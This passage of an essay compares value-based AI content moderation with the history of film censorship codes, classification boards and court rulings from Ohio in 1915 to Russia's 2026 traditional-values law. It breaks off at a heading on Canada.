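# AI Moderation That Judges Values: Lessons from Censorship and Classification Boards

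## Judging values and judging harms

Content moderation means deciding what may appear on an online platform, who may see it and how widely it spreads. Automated systems have done much of this work for years, mostly by looking for specific things a platform forbids, such as nudity or threats. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also judge whether a text or film expresses acceptable values. Value-aware AI moderation uses AI to score content for the values it expresses, and to remove, rate, label or rank it on that basis. Film censors made similar judgments for much of the twentieth century. Censorship boards can ban a film or order cuts before the public sees it, while classification boards mainly assign age ratings and content advice, though some can also refuse to classify a film.

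### One film and four questions

In the 1950s the distributor Kingsley applied to New York State for a licence to show a French film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about a married woman's affair. The state refused, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court, where Justice Potter Stewart recounted it in the Court's 1959 opinion. Four questions help to identify what the officials objected to.

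The film shows Lady Chatterley making "a cuckold of Sir Clifford", as Time's *Law & the Limelight* put it, and the state's Motion Picture Division refused to license it unless Kingsley cut three scenes. It seems unlikely to have harmed anyone in particular. New York's highest court unanimously rejected the idea that the film was obscene, and no one suggested that it would incite viewers to break the law. Defenders of the ban argued that it made attractive a relationship contrary to the moral standards, religion and law of the state's citizens, but Justice Felix Frankfurter, who watched the film before ruling, doubted that it would have offended even the Victorians. The Regents, the state body that reviewed the Division's refusals, objected to the film's values. They upheld the ban on appeal because its whole theme was "the presentation of adultery as a desirable, acceptable and proper pattern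 of behavior".

A harm test restricts content because of the damage it is likely to cause someone. A value test restricts, rates or ranks content because of the attitude or belief it expresses or approves. New York's statute contained both. It barred films that would "incite to crime", and a 1954 amendment barred films that presented sexual immorality as acceptable. The Regents relied on the amendment, and the Supreme Court overturned their decision.

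A harm test requires an official to predict what will happen after people see a film, while a value test requires the official to interpret the film, and interpretations differ. David Lean's *Brief Encounter* (1945) is about two married people who fall in love at a railway station, never consummate the affair and part. Clarke recounts in *Close encounter of the chaste kind* that the Irish censor found "numerous seductive and indelicate situations" in the film and banned it. The British Film Institute's essay *Brief Encounter* describes the film as also celebrating the warmth of a long marriage.

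### From Mill to the Williams Committee

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument for relying on harm alone. He held that a community may use power over one of its members against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that his own good, "either physical or moral", is not reason enough. He meant this to cover public opinion as well as legal penalties, so the principle has some bearing on private platforms too. It still allows speech to be punished when the circumstances make it likely to cause harm. Mill thought the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that someone may deserve punishment for delivering the same opinion to an excited mob.

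A century later Patrick Devlin, an English judge, defended the legal enforcement of morality as such. He argued that a common morality holds a society together as much as its government does, and that a society may use the law to protect either. *The Limits of Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him as saying that the lawmaker should look for "not the true belief but the common belief". Devlin's measure of common belief was what twelve people drawn at random for a jury would agree on. This is close to what film boards and platforms call community standards, meaning what they believe the public accepts, whether or not they have measured it. Devlin thought immorality gave the state a reason to act, but one that liberty or privacy could outweigh, and on that basis he was willing to tolerate private homosexual sex.

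Devlin's main opponent was the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought arguments for enforcing morality rested on "unwarranted assumptions as to matters of fact" or on evaluations that become less convincing under scrutiny. Hart granted that no society lasts without rules about violence, honesty and promises, but a harm test already covers those. To justify enforcing the rest, Devlin needed the much stronger claim that a society is identical with the morality it holds at a given moment, so that any change in its morals destroys it. He offered no evidence of societies that had collapsed because they stopped enforcing their morals. Most theorists in the 1960s thought Hart had won, but opinion has since become more divided. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, notes that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue marking fifty years of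 Hart's book preferred Devlin's side.

Offence is not quite the same as harm or immorality, since people can be offended without suffering any damage. Mill did not accept offence as a ground for coercion, but Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who otherwise wanted to vindicate Mill, did. According to Brubaker's (1986) review of *Offense to Others*, Feinberg asks the reader to imagine a bus ride among passengers who do thirty-one revolting or embarrassing things, then proposes a test that weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how great the offence is, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily. Reasonableness depends on factors such as the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its social value, where it takes place, and whether the motive is spite.

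A film in a cinema does well on this test, because the people who see it have bought a ticket. The only people left to offend are those who stay away but dislike knowing that the film is playing. Feinberg argued that their discomfort comes from believing the film is wrong, and that this belief is their real complaint. A rule that protects them is therefore a value test, even if its wording refers to offence. Brubaker objects that this argument persuades only people who are already liberals, since someone deeply offended by the desecration of a corpse may decide that liberalism is at fault. That is a fair point about whether value tests are ever legitimate, but it does not undermine Feinberg's way of distinguishing them from other tests.

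Britain's Williams Committee, under the philosopher Bernard Williams, tried to turn these ideas into policy in its 1979 report on obscenity and film censorship. It adopted a "harm condition" that the law should suppress conduct only if it can be shown to harm someone. In the chapter *Law, morality and the freedom of expression* (reissued in 2015), the committee observed that nearly everyone who gave evidence accepted this condition, including people who wanted opposite things. According to a summary in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1981), the committee's scheme allowed the law to suppress only material that caused harm "beyond reasonable doubt", but to restrict other material to prevent offence and protect the young.

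The committee made an exception for cinema. Some sadistic scenes had shocked its members, and they were concerned about the medium's "extreme vividness and immediacy". They wanted a statutory board to keep censoring films before release, with the power to refuse them. A critic in Index on Censorship complained that the committee "suddenly abandons" its own principle. The complaint seems largely justified. The committee had set itself a demanding standard of proof, and although vividness might make harm more likely, that is a reason to look for evidence of harm.

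### Harm as a value judgment

The harm condition may not rule much out if people who disagree about everything else can all accept it. In November 1998 fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, noticed that supporters of the closures talked about home values, children and quality of life, not the morality of drinking. He found the same shift from morality to harm in debates over pornography, prostitution, drugs and gay bathhouses. Once every side can claim a harm that is more than trivial, the dispute is about which harms matter and how to weigh them, and the harm principle gives no guidance on either. Feinberg had conceded as much when he left the weighing to the legislator's "own fallible judgment". Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, wanted to retire the principle.

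A deeper version of this objection is that deciding what counts as a harm already requires a value judgment. A tennis professional who loses a final suffers a setback, as does a shopkeeper whose rival sells a better product, yet few people would want a law to prevent either. Feinberg dealt with such cases by counting a setback as a harm only if it results from wrongful conduct, but then one has to decide what is wrongful before one can say what is harmful.

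The objection also applies to online moderation. Platforms have long used software that scores comments for "toxicity", and they present the removal of toxic comments as a matter of health and safety. The software tends to give high scores to swearing by angry feminists and to slurs that minorities have reclaimed, and it can miss hostility towards minorities in calm, educated prose. Left-wing critics conclude that these systems enforce white, middle-class norms of civility in the name of harm prevention. They want moderators to consider who is speaking to whom, though they admit that platforms would then have to guess users' identities or ask for them. Leaving everything up would not avoid the problem because, as teaching material from Northeastern University points out, a "neutral" policy favours free expression over the welfare of harassed users.

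The objection shows that facts alone cannot settle how much harm justifies a ban, but harm tests still differ from value tests because other people can check a claim of harm. The Williams Committee spent a long chapter checking such claims about pornography and violence. *Harms?* (reissued in 2015) sorts the evidence into three classes: individual cases in which someone had linked a crime to such material, experiments on how people react to it, and statistics that compare recorded crime with its availability. Each class has weaknesses. Nobody commits a crime in an experiment, for example, so researchers have to infer from aggression in the laboratory what people would do outside it. But the inquiry could have either supported the claim of harm or failed to support it, and according to the *Preface to this edition* (2015), the committee found no robust evidence that encountering pornographic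 content causes harm. No inquiry of this kind could have shown that the Regents were wrong about adultery. A survey might have measured how many New Yorkers disapproved of it, but that would not settle whether a film may contradict the majority's view.

When a rule is supposed to test for harm, it makes sense to ask who gets hurt and what evidence would count against the claim. Chief Judge Conway of New York's highest court defended the ban on the film *Lady Chatterley's Lover* by appealing to harm. He wrote that the law is "concerned with effect" and that a film can corrupt public morals without being obscene. He seems to have feared that viewers would come to think adultery proper. If the only harm is that people may adopt an opinion, the rule is a value test, whatever its wording.

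### What boards do with a judgment

Censorship boards work by prior restraint, which means that a work needs official permission before it can be published or shown. A distributor submits a film, an official watches it and checks it against the grounds for censorship listed in the statute, and the distributor can usually appeal. Ireland's Censorship of Films Act of 1923 gave the job to a single Film Censor, who could ban or cut a film that was "in the opinion of the censor" indecent, obscene, blasphemous or contrary to public morality. Film Ireland's *In the Name of the Censor* counts only nine holders of the post between 1923 and 2008, all of them men.

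Removal is the most severe of the four consequences a judgment can have, and the Irish office has imposed it under both kinds of test. It applied a harm test when it banned Oliver Stone's *Natural Born Killers* for its violence and what McGonagle (2001), in *Jurisdiction over Broadcast Film*, calls its "propensity to incite to crime". The ban on *Brief Encounter* is harder to classify. The censor's phrase about indelicate situations refers to what is on the screen, but Film Ireland attributes the ban to the same concern for the institution of marriage that led the office to cut *Casablanca*. A board can apply a value test and record a different reason. Irish cinemas did not show *Brief Encounter* for another seventeen years, and then only with cuts.

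An age rating is milder than a cut or a ban. From early on, the Irish censor could restrict films to adults but rarely did. James Montgomery, the first censor, believed that adults-only certificates would arouse adolescents' curiosity and draw them in, so he had to cut a film, ban it, or let everyone see it, including children. Age ratings came into use while Conor Maguire chaired the appeals board, from 1965 to 1973. According to University College Cork's note on a photograph of Maguire, they allowed Irish cinemas to show films about adultery or homosexuality for the first time. By the 2000s, the censor could give *Closer*, a drama about sexual betrayal, an 18 certificate and explain why in a letter, quoted in The Irish Times' *Appeals board restricts Nichols film*.

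Boards also attach labels. According to the legal newsletter IRIS, the censor passed *The Passion of the Christ* uncut on condition that all its advertising carried a warning about explicit violence. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) cleared *Brief Encounter* for cinemas in September 1945 and looked at it again in 2015. The advice in its 2015 entry for the film reads "adultery theme, suicide references". The BBFC thus informs viewers that the film has an adultery theme without passing judgment on adultery.

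Platforms impose a fourth consequence, ranking, which has no real counterpart in the work of film boards. A former member of Meta's AI safety staff explains in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that a platform applies separate standards to what it hosts, what it promotes, what it recommends to people who did not ask for it, and what it accepts as advertising. The standards get stricter as the platform takes a more active part and the potential audience grows. This is sensible because declining to recommend a post is a smaller step than deleting it. But unlike a distributor whose film the censor banned, someone whose post has dropped down the rankings may never find out.

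### From word lists to written policies

The simplest automated moderation compares each post with a list of forbidden words. It cannot tell a slur from a quotation of one, and it misses deliberate misspellings. Platforms therefore trained classifiers, programs that learn from many labelled examples to recognise content such as nudity or hate speech. Forum AI describes how users evaded these too by putting text inside images and using coded language that changed from week to week. Safety teams then turned to behavioural signals. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and instead measure how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared it. This worked better and was easier to defend in public, because the platform could say it was judging conduct rather than opinions.

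None of these methods suits a value test. A word list cannot tell a film that recommends adultery from one that condemns it, and the speed of resharing is irrelevant. A classifier could in principle learn the difference, but only after people had labelled many examples, and they would have to label them again if the rule changed.

With a large language model, the operator can write the rule in ordinary language, as a policy prompt. The model receives the prompt together with the post, script or transcript, and returns a verdict, often with a score and a reason. To change the rule, the operator edits the prompt, without collecting new examples or training a new program. No examiner has to sit through the film, so judging one more item costs very little. Researchers can separately measure how accurately models apply the rule.

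The technique works the same way for harm tests and value tests. An operator could ask whether a post is likely to incite violence, or could paste in New York's 1954 amendment and ask whether a story presents adultery as acceptable. Hollywood's Production Code or Russia's values law would work equally well as a prompt. In the past, the cost of human reviewers limited how much material anyone could check against a value test. New York's officials could examine films because the number was manageable, but no state could have paid people to check every private letter for views on marriage. That limit has largely gone for digital text.

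## How written codes defined acceptable values

Some censorship codes would work much better than others as policy prompts because of their wording. T. P. O'Connor, president of the British Board of Film Censors (now the BBFC), gave an inquiry into cinema a list of 43 grounds for objecting to a film, which the inquiry published in 1917. One was "nude figures", which an examiner or a language model could apply with little interpretation. Hollywood's Production Code of 1930, however, required films to present "correct standards of life". The studios that adopted the Code did not define these standards, so whoever applied the rule had to decide what they were.

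### Depictions and messages

Most of O'Connor's grounds name a depiction, such as "men and women in bed together" or "the effects of vitriol throwing" (acid attacks). A film that condemned acid attacks broke the rule as much as one that relished them, so the examiner did not need to consider the film-maker's view. A few grounds concern a message instead. The board objected to scenes "holding up the King's uniform to contempt or ridicule", so a film could show a soldier as long as it treated his uniform with respect.

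A rule against a depiction can still rest on a value judgment. The Production Code banned "miscegenation", which it defined as sexual relationships between the white and black races. Examiners only had to check whether a film showed such a relationship, so they could apply the rule consistently. But the rule was not neutral, because it enforced the drafters' racist value judgment.

The Code's general principles mostly concern a film's message. A film was never to throw the audience's sympathy "to the side of crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin". To apply this, an examiner has to work out where a film directs the audience's sympathy, which may depend on the casting, the music or the last scene. The drafters added a list of reasons that helped somewhat by distinguishing sympathy for a sinner from sympathy for the sin. Viewers could understand what drove a man to murder as long as they did not come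 to approve of it. The distinction is sensible, but two examiners could accept it and still disagree about a particular film.

American comics publishers adopted their own code in 1954, during a public panic over comics and juvenile delinquency. They tried to control the message of stories by prescribing the plot, requiring that "in every instance good shall triumph over evil". An editor could easily check whether a story's ending met that rule. Other clauses needed more interpretation. Divorce could not be "represented as desirable", and a story could not portray policemen or judges in a way that would "create disrespect for established authority". It is hard to say whether a story about one corrupt policeman would create such disrespect.

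Ireland's Censorship of Publications Act of 1929 covered books and periodicals. The Minister for Justice could ban a book after a board reported that it was "in its general tendency indecent or obscene", or that it advocated "the unnatural prevention of conception" or abortion. The rule on birth control was a value test because it applied to advocacy. It covered a pamphlet that argued for contraception in decent language, but not a novel whose characters used contraceptives, unless the novel also recommended them.

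China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are unusual because they impose a positive duty. People who provide or use these services must uphold the "core socialist values", a Communist Party list of twelve that includes patriotism, honesty and friendship. The accompanying technical standard, first issued in 2024, gives engineers a list of 31 risks to check for, eight of them classed as violations of core socialist values. These eight include inciting subversion of state power, damaging the national image, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. The last is a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits, and none specifically covers honesty or friendship. A company that tests its model against the standard is therefore checking mainly for threats to the state and for content that was already illegal.

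### Russia's seventeen values

Russia has gone further than most countries in writing its values down. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists 17 "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including life, dignity, patriotism, a strong family, creative labour, mercy, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material (Antonova, 2026, *Госдуму возмутило современное кино*). Earlier Russian legislation had not directly listed moral values, according to *Consolidation of traditional values in Russian legislation*.

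Since 1 March 2026 a federal law has applied this list to films. It prohibits distributing works that "discredit traditional Russian spiritual and moral values and/or propagandise the rejection thereof", as translated in Bondarev's *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content* (2026). Discrediting and propagandising both involve conveying a message, so showing an unhappy marriage should not by itself break the rule. In *Кино и традиции*, the political scientist Atamanenko (2026) argues that a film does not reject any value just by depicting a troubled family, and that conflict on screen often helps explain why a value matters.

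The Ministry of Culture enforces the law in two ways. A film needs a distribution certificate before cinemas can show it, and the ministry can refuse or revoke one on the new ground, which is a form of prior restraint. For online films without a certificate, the ministry relies on complaints, under a procedure that will remain in effect until September 2030, according to Bondarev's *Ministry of Culture publishes procedure for complaint-based content checks* (2026). Anyone can submit a link to a film, and an expert council has 20 working days to review it. If the council finds a violation, the media regulator Roskomnadzor notifies the platform, which has 24 hours to remove the film. Social networks must also monitor their own sites for films the ministry has already rejected, according to the consultancy B1's *Changes to the rules for the distribution of audiovisual works in Russia* (2025).

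On 18 November 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill at first reading that would add fines. Kommersant's *Госдума поддержала штрафы за показ кино с дискредитацией традиционных ценностей* (2026) gives the main amounts, which apply to streaming services and social networks:

| Offence | Maximum fine, first time | Maximum fine, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing a prohibited film | 700,000 roubles (about $8,500) | 3 million roubles |
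| Failing to remove it within 24 hours of Roskomnadzor's demand | 1 million roubles | 5 million roubles (about $61,000) |

These limits apply to companies. RAPSI's *ГД одобрила в I чтении штрафы за дискредитацию традиционных ценностей в кино* (2026) reports that an individual who owns a service would pay up to 10,000 roubles for distributing a prohibited film, and a company official up to 100,000. The Ministry of Culture would bring cases over distribution, and Roskomnadzor over failure to remove. If parliament passes the bill, it will take effect on 1 March 2027.

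The bill exempts films with a valid certificate and films that were online before 1 March 2026. A platform would also avoid the fine if it removed a film within a day of the ministry revoking the film's certificate. Sergei Boyarsky, one of the bill's four sponsors, said that the ministry's experts would respond to complaints from viewers and public organisations about egregious content (Popov, 2026, *Зритель*).

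Supporters of the bill have described it as narrower than it is. According to Moskva 24's *В ГД заявили, что штрафы за дискредитацию ценностей не коснутся обычных граждан* (2026), the Duma said fines would fall on owners who refuse to remove intentional propaganda against the values. But under the bill, distributing a prohibited film is an offence even if the owner never refuses to remove it, and the prohibition that Bondarev translates does not mention intent.

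### How much the terms leave open

A rule can name a depiction and still be vague. O'Connor's list includes "indelicate sexual situations" but does not define "indelicate". The Irish Act of 1929 did define "indecent", but the definition included anything "suggestive of" sexual immorality, so the reader still had to decide what was suggestive and what was immoral.

The Russian list leaves more room for interpretation than any of these, because its terms are abstract and can conflict. Antonova imagines a film in which friends help a woman escape her husband's anger and hide her infidelity. The friends show mutual aid at the expense of a strong family, and both values are on the list. The only ranking in the decree puts the spiritual above the material. According to Memorial's *Will films be banned in Russia from 1 March?* (2026), the government also uses the phrase "traditional values" to help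 decide which foreign countries count as friendly.

A good expert panel could make up for some of this vagueness by publishing its criteria, but in March 2026 the expert council still had no named members. When the fines bill reached the Duma in November, the Communist deputy Alexei Kurinny asked who the experts were and where anyone trained as a specialist in traditional values. Boyarsky answered neither question, saying only that the law had been working since March and that deputies could have asked the ministry themselves.

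Kommersant reports that streaming services have responded by removing many scenes that did not formally fall under any ban. Atamanenko thinks this makes economic sense when penalties are large and nobody is sure what counts as a violation. He expects small services to suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers and weaker links with the regulator. Even before the law took effect, two services had removed nudity and a reference to suicide from Nikita Mikhalkov's *Burnt by the Sun* (1994), and another had deleted Volodymyr Zelensky from scenes in a Russian series.

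### Context and artistic merit

O'Connor's list has no general exception for good films, but it includes a few qualifiers, such as the objection to "unnecessary exhibition of under-clothing", which implies that some exhibition was acceptable. The Production Code made more room for context. Films had to present correct standards of life "subject only to the requirements of drama and entertainment", and the drafters accepted that adultery was "sometimes necessary plot material".

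The Irish Act dealt with merit most directly. It said the board "may" consider a book's literary, artistic, scientific or historic importance, as well as its language, its likely circulation and the kind of person likely to read it. A policy prompt could usefully include these factors. But the Act didn't require the board to consider them, so a board that ignored a novel's merit was still following the law.

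The comics publishers at first allowed stories about evil only where "the intent is to illustrate a moral issue", and banned vampires and werewolves. In 1971 they allowed vampires if writers handled them "in the classic tradition" of *Dracula* and other respected books. Reviewers then had to judge reputation instead of merit, which is easier but does not help a new writer.

The Russian ban, as translated, has no exception for artistic merit, and neither does the values clause in China's measures. During the Duma debate, Alexei Vereshchagin, a deputy from the nationalist LDPR party, asked who would protect honest war films that show cruelty and suffering. Boyarsky answered that "we and common sense" would. He said the law was aimed at plots that deliberately discredit life as a value, for example by glorifying suicide. This is a reasonable way to read a film, but the ministry does not have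 to follow the sponsor's explanation. The exemptions in the fines bill depend on a film's paperwork and the date it went online, not its quality.

### *Anna Karenina* under five codes

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* is about a married woman who leaves her husband and son for an army officer, Count Vronsky. Tolstoy treats Anna with great sympathy, but she loses her place in society and throws herself under a train. An examiner would focus on a different part of the story under each code.

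| Code | Words that apply to the affair | What the examiner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor's list, 1917 | "illicit relationships" | Whether a film of the novel contains one |
| Irish Act, 1929 | "inciting to sexual immorality" | Whether the book's general tendency is indecent, perhaps weighing its literary merit |
| Production Code, 1930 | adultery must not be "presented attractively" | Whether a film makes the affair look appealing |
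| Comics Code, 1954 | "neither to be hinted at nor portrayed" | Whether a comic-book version mentions the affair at all |
| Russian law, 2026 | "discredit" a strong family | Whether a film lowers the standing of the family |

O'Connor's list and the Comics Code, applied literally, rule out Anna Karenina whatever its moral. The other three codes, including Hollywood's, leave room for argument. When MGM filmed the novel with Greta Garbo in 1935, it negotiated the script with the industry's censors. The producer, David O. Selznick, recalled that the censors would not allow any mention of Anna's child by Vronsky. The film-makers also had to remove anything resembling a passionate affair and show that Vronsky suffered as well as Anna. Hollywood's code has no clause on illegitimate children or on how much a lover must suffer. The censors presumably derived these demands from its rules on adultery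 and sympathy, but a screenwriter could not have predicted them from reading it.

*Anna Karenina* came up again in Russia in December 2026. RBC's *Клишас оценил «Анну Каренину» и «Осенний марафон» на дискредитацию* (2026) discusses how the law applies to the novel and to *Autumn Marathon*, a 1979 Soviet comedy about a man who cannot choose between his wife and his mistress. Directors and producers had complained that they no longer knew how to make films about family problems. Their confusion is understandable, because Anna's affair breaks up a family, but a film that pities her could claim to promote mercy, also one of the 17 values. Her death raises a separate problem, given Boyarsky's example of films that glorify suicide. Few readers would accuse Tolstoy of that, but a director who presented her death as a release might have more trouble.

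### Leaving definitions to the courts

Complaints about definitions come from inside the Russian film industry as well as from outside it. Karen Shakhnazarov, who runs the Mosfilm studio, said that discrediting traditional values could cover "a fairly wide range of things" and that its meaning was unclear, according to Govorit Moskva's *Карен Шахназаров назвал поспешным закон о дискредитации традиционных ценностей в кино*. He doubted that such matters needed a law. A research centre on religion and law at Moscow's Higher School of Economics had warned in August 2025 of "subjective and potentially arbitrary decisions".

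Senator Andrei Klishas, who is not one of the bill's sponsors, told RBC that no new rules were needed and that courts would decide the difficult cases. He has a point, because legislators cannot anticipate every plot, and courts in many countries have clarified loosely defined terms case by case. But in Kulikovskikh (2026), *Юрист предупредил о тупике в законе про антитрадиционное кино*, the lawyer Stanislav Rozenko expects judges to struggle because they have no clear legal definitions to work from.

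A bigger difficulty is that many hard cases may never reach a judge. A platform must remove a film within 24 hours or face a growing fine, so it has little reason to go to court over one title. The director might have more reason to sue, but Bondarev points out that Russian law does not require platforms to tell rights holders when they alter a film to comply. Courts can clarify the law only through the cases people bring, and directors are unlikely to sue over cuts they do not know about.

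### Codes as evidence and as prompts

A written code is good evidence of what its drafters wanted, or at least of what they were willing to say they wanted. O'Connor's objections to "references to controversial politics" and "relations of capital and labour" show that the British board was trying to keep political disputes off the screen as well as sex and violence. The Irish Act shows that the state wanted to suppress arguments for birth control. Neither text shows how often or how strictly officials enforced these rules, or who influenced those officials.

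The first refusals under Russia's new law show how much decisions can differ from what a written code suggests. On 4 March 2026, three days after the law took effect, the ministry refused a certificate to *Nuremberg*, a drama about the trials of Nazi leaders. Historical memory is one of the decree's 17 values, so someone who had read only the decree might have expected officials to welcome the film. Global Voices' *Forbidden movies* (2026) reports that the ministry cited a provision on "other cases defined by federal laws", which does not identify a value or a scene. The ministry might also have refused the film without the new law. In 2023, it refused a certificate to Alexander Sokurov's *Fairytale* and revoked the certificate of *Ayta*, a thriller from Yakutia, for "destructive information" contrary to the unity of Russia's peoples.

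A model given the Russian rule in a policy prompt would receive the same 17 terms and two verbs. It would have to decide what counts as discrediting a family, whether a sad ending makes up for a sympathetic adulteress, and whether mercy outweighs marriage. Human examiners have to guess too, but a deputy can at least ask who they are. The model could score every film in a catalogue within hours, and the scores would look equally precise whether the rule had settled the matter or the model had guessed.

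The operator can make the prompt more precise by adding definitions and examples, but must then make the decisions that the legislators avoided. The operator may also be tempted to screen for depictions, which are easier to detect than messages, much as the Chinese standard replaced twelve values with a list of prohibited content. The media group Gazprom-Media has reportedly spent several hundred million roubles on Predicto, an AI system that screens films on two Russian platforms. According to Bondarev, it flags references to drugs and alcohol, among other things. A reference to alcohol is fairly easy to find, but it does not alone show whether the film approves of drinking.

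## What courts have let value tests do

Film distributors were challenging vague censorship rules in court by 1915. American distributors lost at first, but from 1952 they won most of the cases that reached the US Supreme Court. Courts in other countries have allowed censors more discretion, sometimes under nearly identical rules.

### From Ohio to *The Miracle*

Ohio's censorship board could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), a distributor challenged the whole statute without relying on any one film. It argued that these words set no standard, so examiners would apply their own views and might discriminate against films with a message. The US Supreme Court replied that general terms "get precision from the sense and experience of men".

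The Court also held that showing films was "a business pure and simple", which Ohio's guarantee of free speech did not cover. It accepted that films could convey ideas, but thought the circus could too. It considered films especially capable of evil because they were attractive and drew audiences that included children.

The Court abandoned this view in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). The case concerned *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes her pregnancy is miraculous. New York licensed the film, and while it ran in New York City for about eight weeks, the state's Board of Regents received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it. Three Regents watched the film and reported that there was a basis for calling it "sacrilegious". The full board agreed and withdrew the licence. New York's highest court took "sacrilegious" to mean that no film could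 treat a religion with "contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule".

The Supreme Court objected that the word gave a censor "no charts but those provided by the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies", so even a careful censor would end up favouring some religions over others. It also said the state had no legitimate interest in protecting religions from views they disliked, at least none that could justify stopping a film in advance. A clearer definition might have met the first objection, but not the second.

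### Why a clearer rule failed

New York had banned *La Ronde*, a French film about a chain of love affairs, as "immoral". After the Supreme Court overturned the ban in 1954, the legislature tried to write a clearer rule. That same year it defined "immoral" in the amendment that the Regents later used against *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

In *Kingsley Pictures Corp. v. Regents* (1959), Justice Stewart's majority opinion held that New York had banned the film because it "advocates an idea". He wrote that the First Amendment protects the advocacy of ideas, including ideas that most people reject, and protects eloquent advocacy as much as unconvincing advocacy. New York had made its rule more precise, which made it easier to see that the rule was a value test.

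All nine justices voted to lift the ban, but four did not accept Stewart's reasoning. Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by two others, thought New York's courts had interpreted the rule as covering obscene or inciting portrayals of immorality, not opinions. He would have kept the rule and held only that the state could not apply it to this film.

Justice Tom Clark thought the rule was still too vague. One viewer may think a film glorifies an idea while another finds no such lesson in it, and the judges in this case had disagreed in this way. Three of the justices saw only a "rather pathetic" love triangle, while at least three of New York's judges had seen a recommendation of adultery. Clark said he would have accepted a ban on films that "portray acts of sexual immorality", because it would have depended on what a film depicts rather than what it teaches. Like most of O'Connor's list,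 such a rule would also apply to films that condemn adultery.

Justice Hugo Black had not watched the film and did not think he should. He wrote that the Court was about the most inappropriate "Supreme Board of Censors" that anyone could find. He argued that if judges had to view each film and decide whether it was too bad to show, each would rely largely on a personal standard of immorality, and filmmakers could not know in advance what was allowed. This objection holds for any case-by-case value test, whoever applies it.

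### The safeguards in *Freedman*

A state that may censor some films still needs a fair way of identifying them. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, set out to test Maryland's licensing law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the state's censorship board. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the film as an unobjectionable French film about the 1916 Irish revolution. Maryland conceded that it would have received a licence, but the state's courts convicted Freedman for failing to apply.

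The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It did not forbid states to require advance submission, but it held that this kind of prior restraint needs three safeguards:

1. **The censor has the burden of proof.** In a criminal trial for obscenity, the state has to make its case. In Maryland, an exhibitor whose film the board had rejected had to start court proceedings and persuade a judge that the Constitution protected it. The Court held that the censor must prove the opposite.
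2. **Any restraint before judgment is brief.** Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Maryland gave its board no deadline, and an exhibitor could not show a rejected film while an appeal was under way. The Court wanted a judge to make the final decision because "the censor's business is to censor", which could leave a censor less sensitive to free expression than an independent court.
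3. **A court decides promptly.** A refusal can discourage an exhibitor even if it is temporary or mistaken. In the only reported Maryland case that gave the timing, the first court decision took four months and the final one six. An exhibitor might have too little at stake in one film to fight for that long, and a distributor could simply show it in other states.

The Supreme Court pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. That procedure guaranteed a hearing within a day of the parties setting out their positions, and a decision within two days of the hearing. Three years later the Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that gave the censor 50 to 57 days to go to court. Justices Black and William O. Douglas would have prohibited all film censorship, however quick.

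Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion in *Freedman*, noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, but he cited only three. Distributors probably sued when they expected to win, so these reversals do not show how often the board was wrong. Judgments in general are poor evidence of a board's routine work. They show what was lawful only in the few disputes that someone was willing to pay to litigate, and they leave out the cuts that distributors accepted.

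### Vague age ratings

Dallas adopted a film ordinance in 1965 with much better procedures than Maryland's. A board of nine unpaid citizens classified films as suitable or not suitable for people under 16. If an exhibitor rejected a classification, the board had to go to court within three days. The Supreme Court still struck down the ordinance in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968) because of its wording.

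The ordinance's definition turned an apparent harm test into a value test. One ground for restricting a film was that it was likely to encourage delinquency or sexual promiscuity among the young. The ordinance treated a film as likely to do this if it would probably give them the impression that such conduct was "profitable, desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted", so the board did not need evidence that any young person would behave differently after seeing the film.

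The film was the comedy *Viva Maria*. Five board members watched it, but eight voted to restrict it, and the board gave no reasons. Two members later testified that some scenes went against "acceptable and approved behavior", but they conceded that viewers had to infer the promiscuity. The film also showed clergymen in farcical violence, and the two members admitted that sacrilege might have influenced the decision, although the ordinance did not mention it. The trial judge said that "two or three features" looked unsuitable to him and, when asked for formal findings, replied that he was too busy.

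The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down by 8 votes to 1, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas*. Dallas had argued that it was only classifying films, but Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that vague rules do similar damage when they lead to an age rating instead of a ban. A producer who cannot tell what the rules mean may make only bland films to avoid losing the young audience. The city's aim of protecting children did not excuse the vagueness. On the same day, the Court upheld a New York law on selling sexual material to minors that defined its terms more narrowly.

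Marshall also rejected the idea that a full rehearing before a judge would make up for a vague rule, since the judge would have to apply the same words. AI moderation could have the same problem if a platform let users appeal from one language model to another with the same vague policy prompt.

By 1968 the Court had rejected many licensing terms for vagueness. One was Ohio's wording about moral, educational or amusing films, which the Court had upheld in 1915 and struck down in 1954.

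### Canada's move from morality to harm

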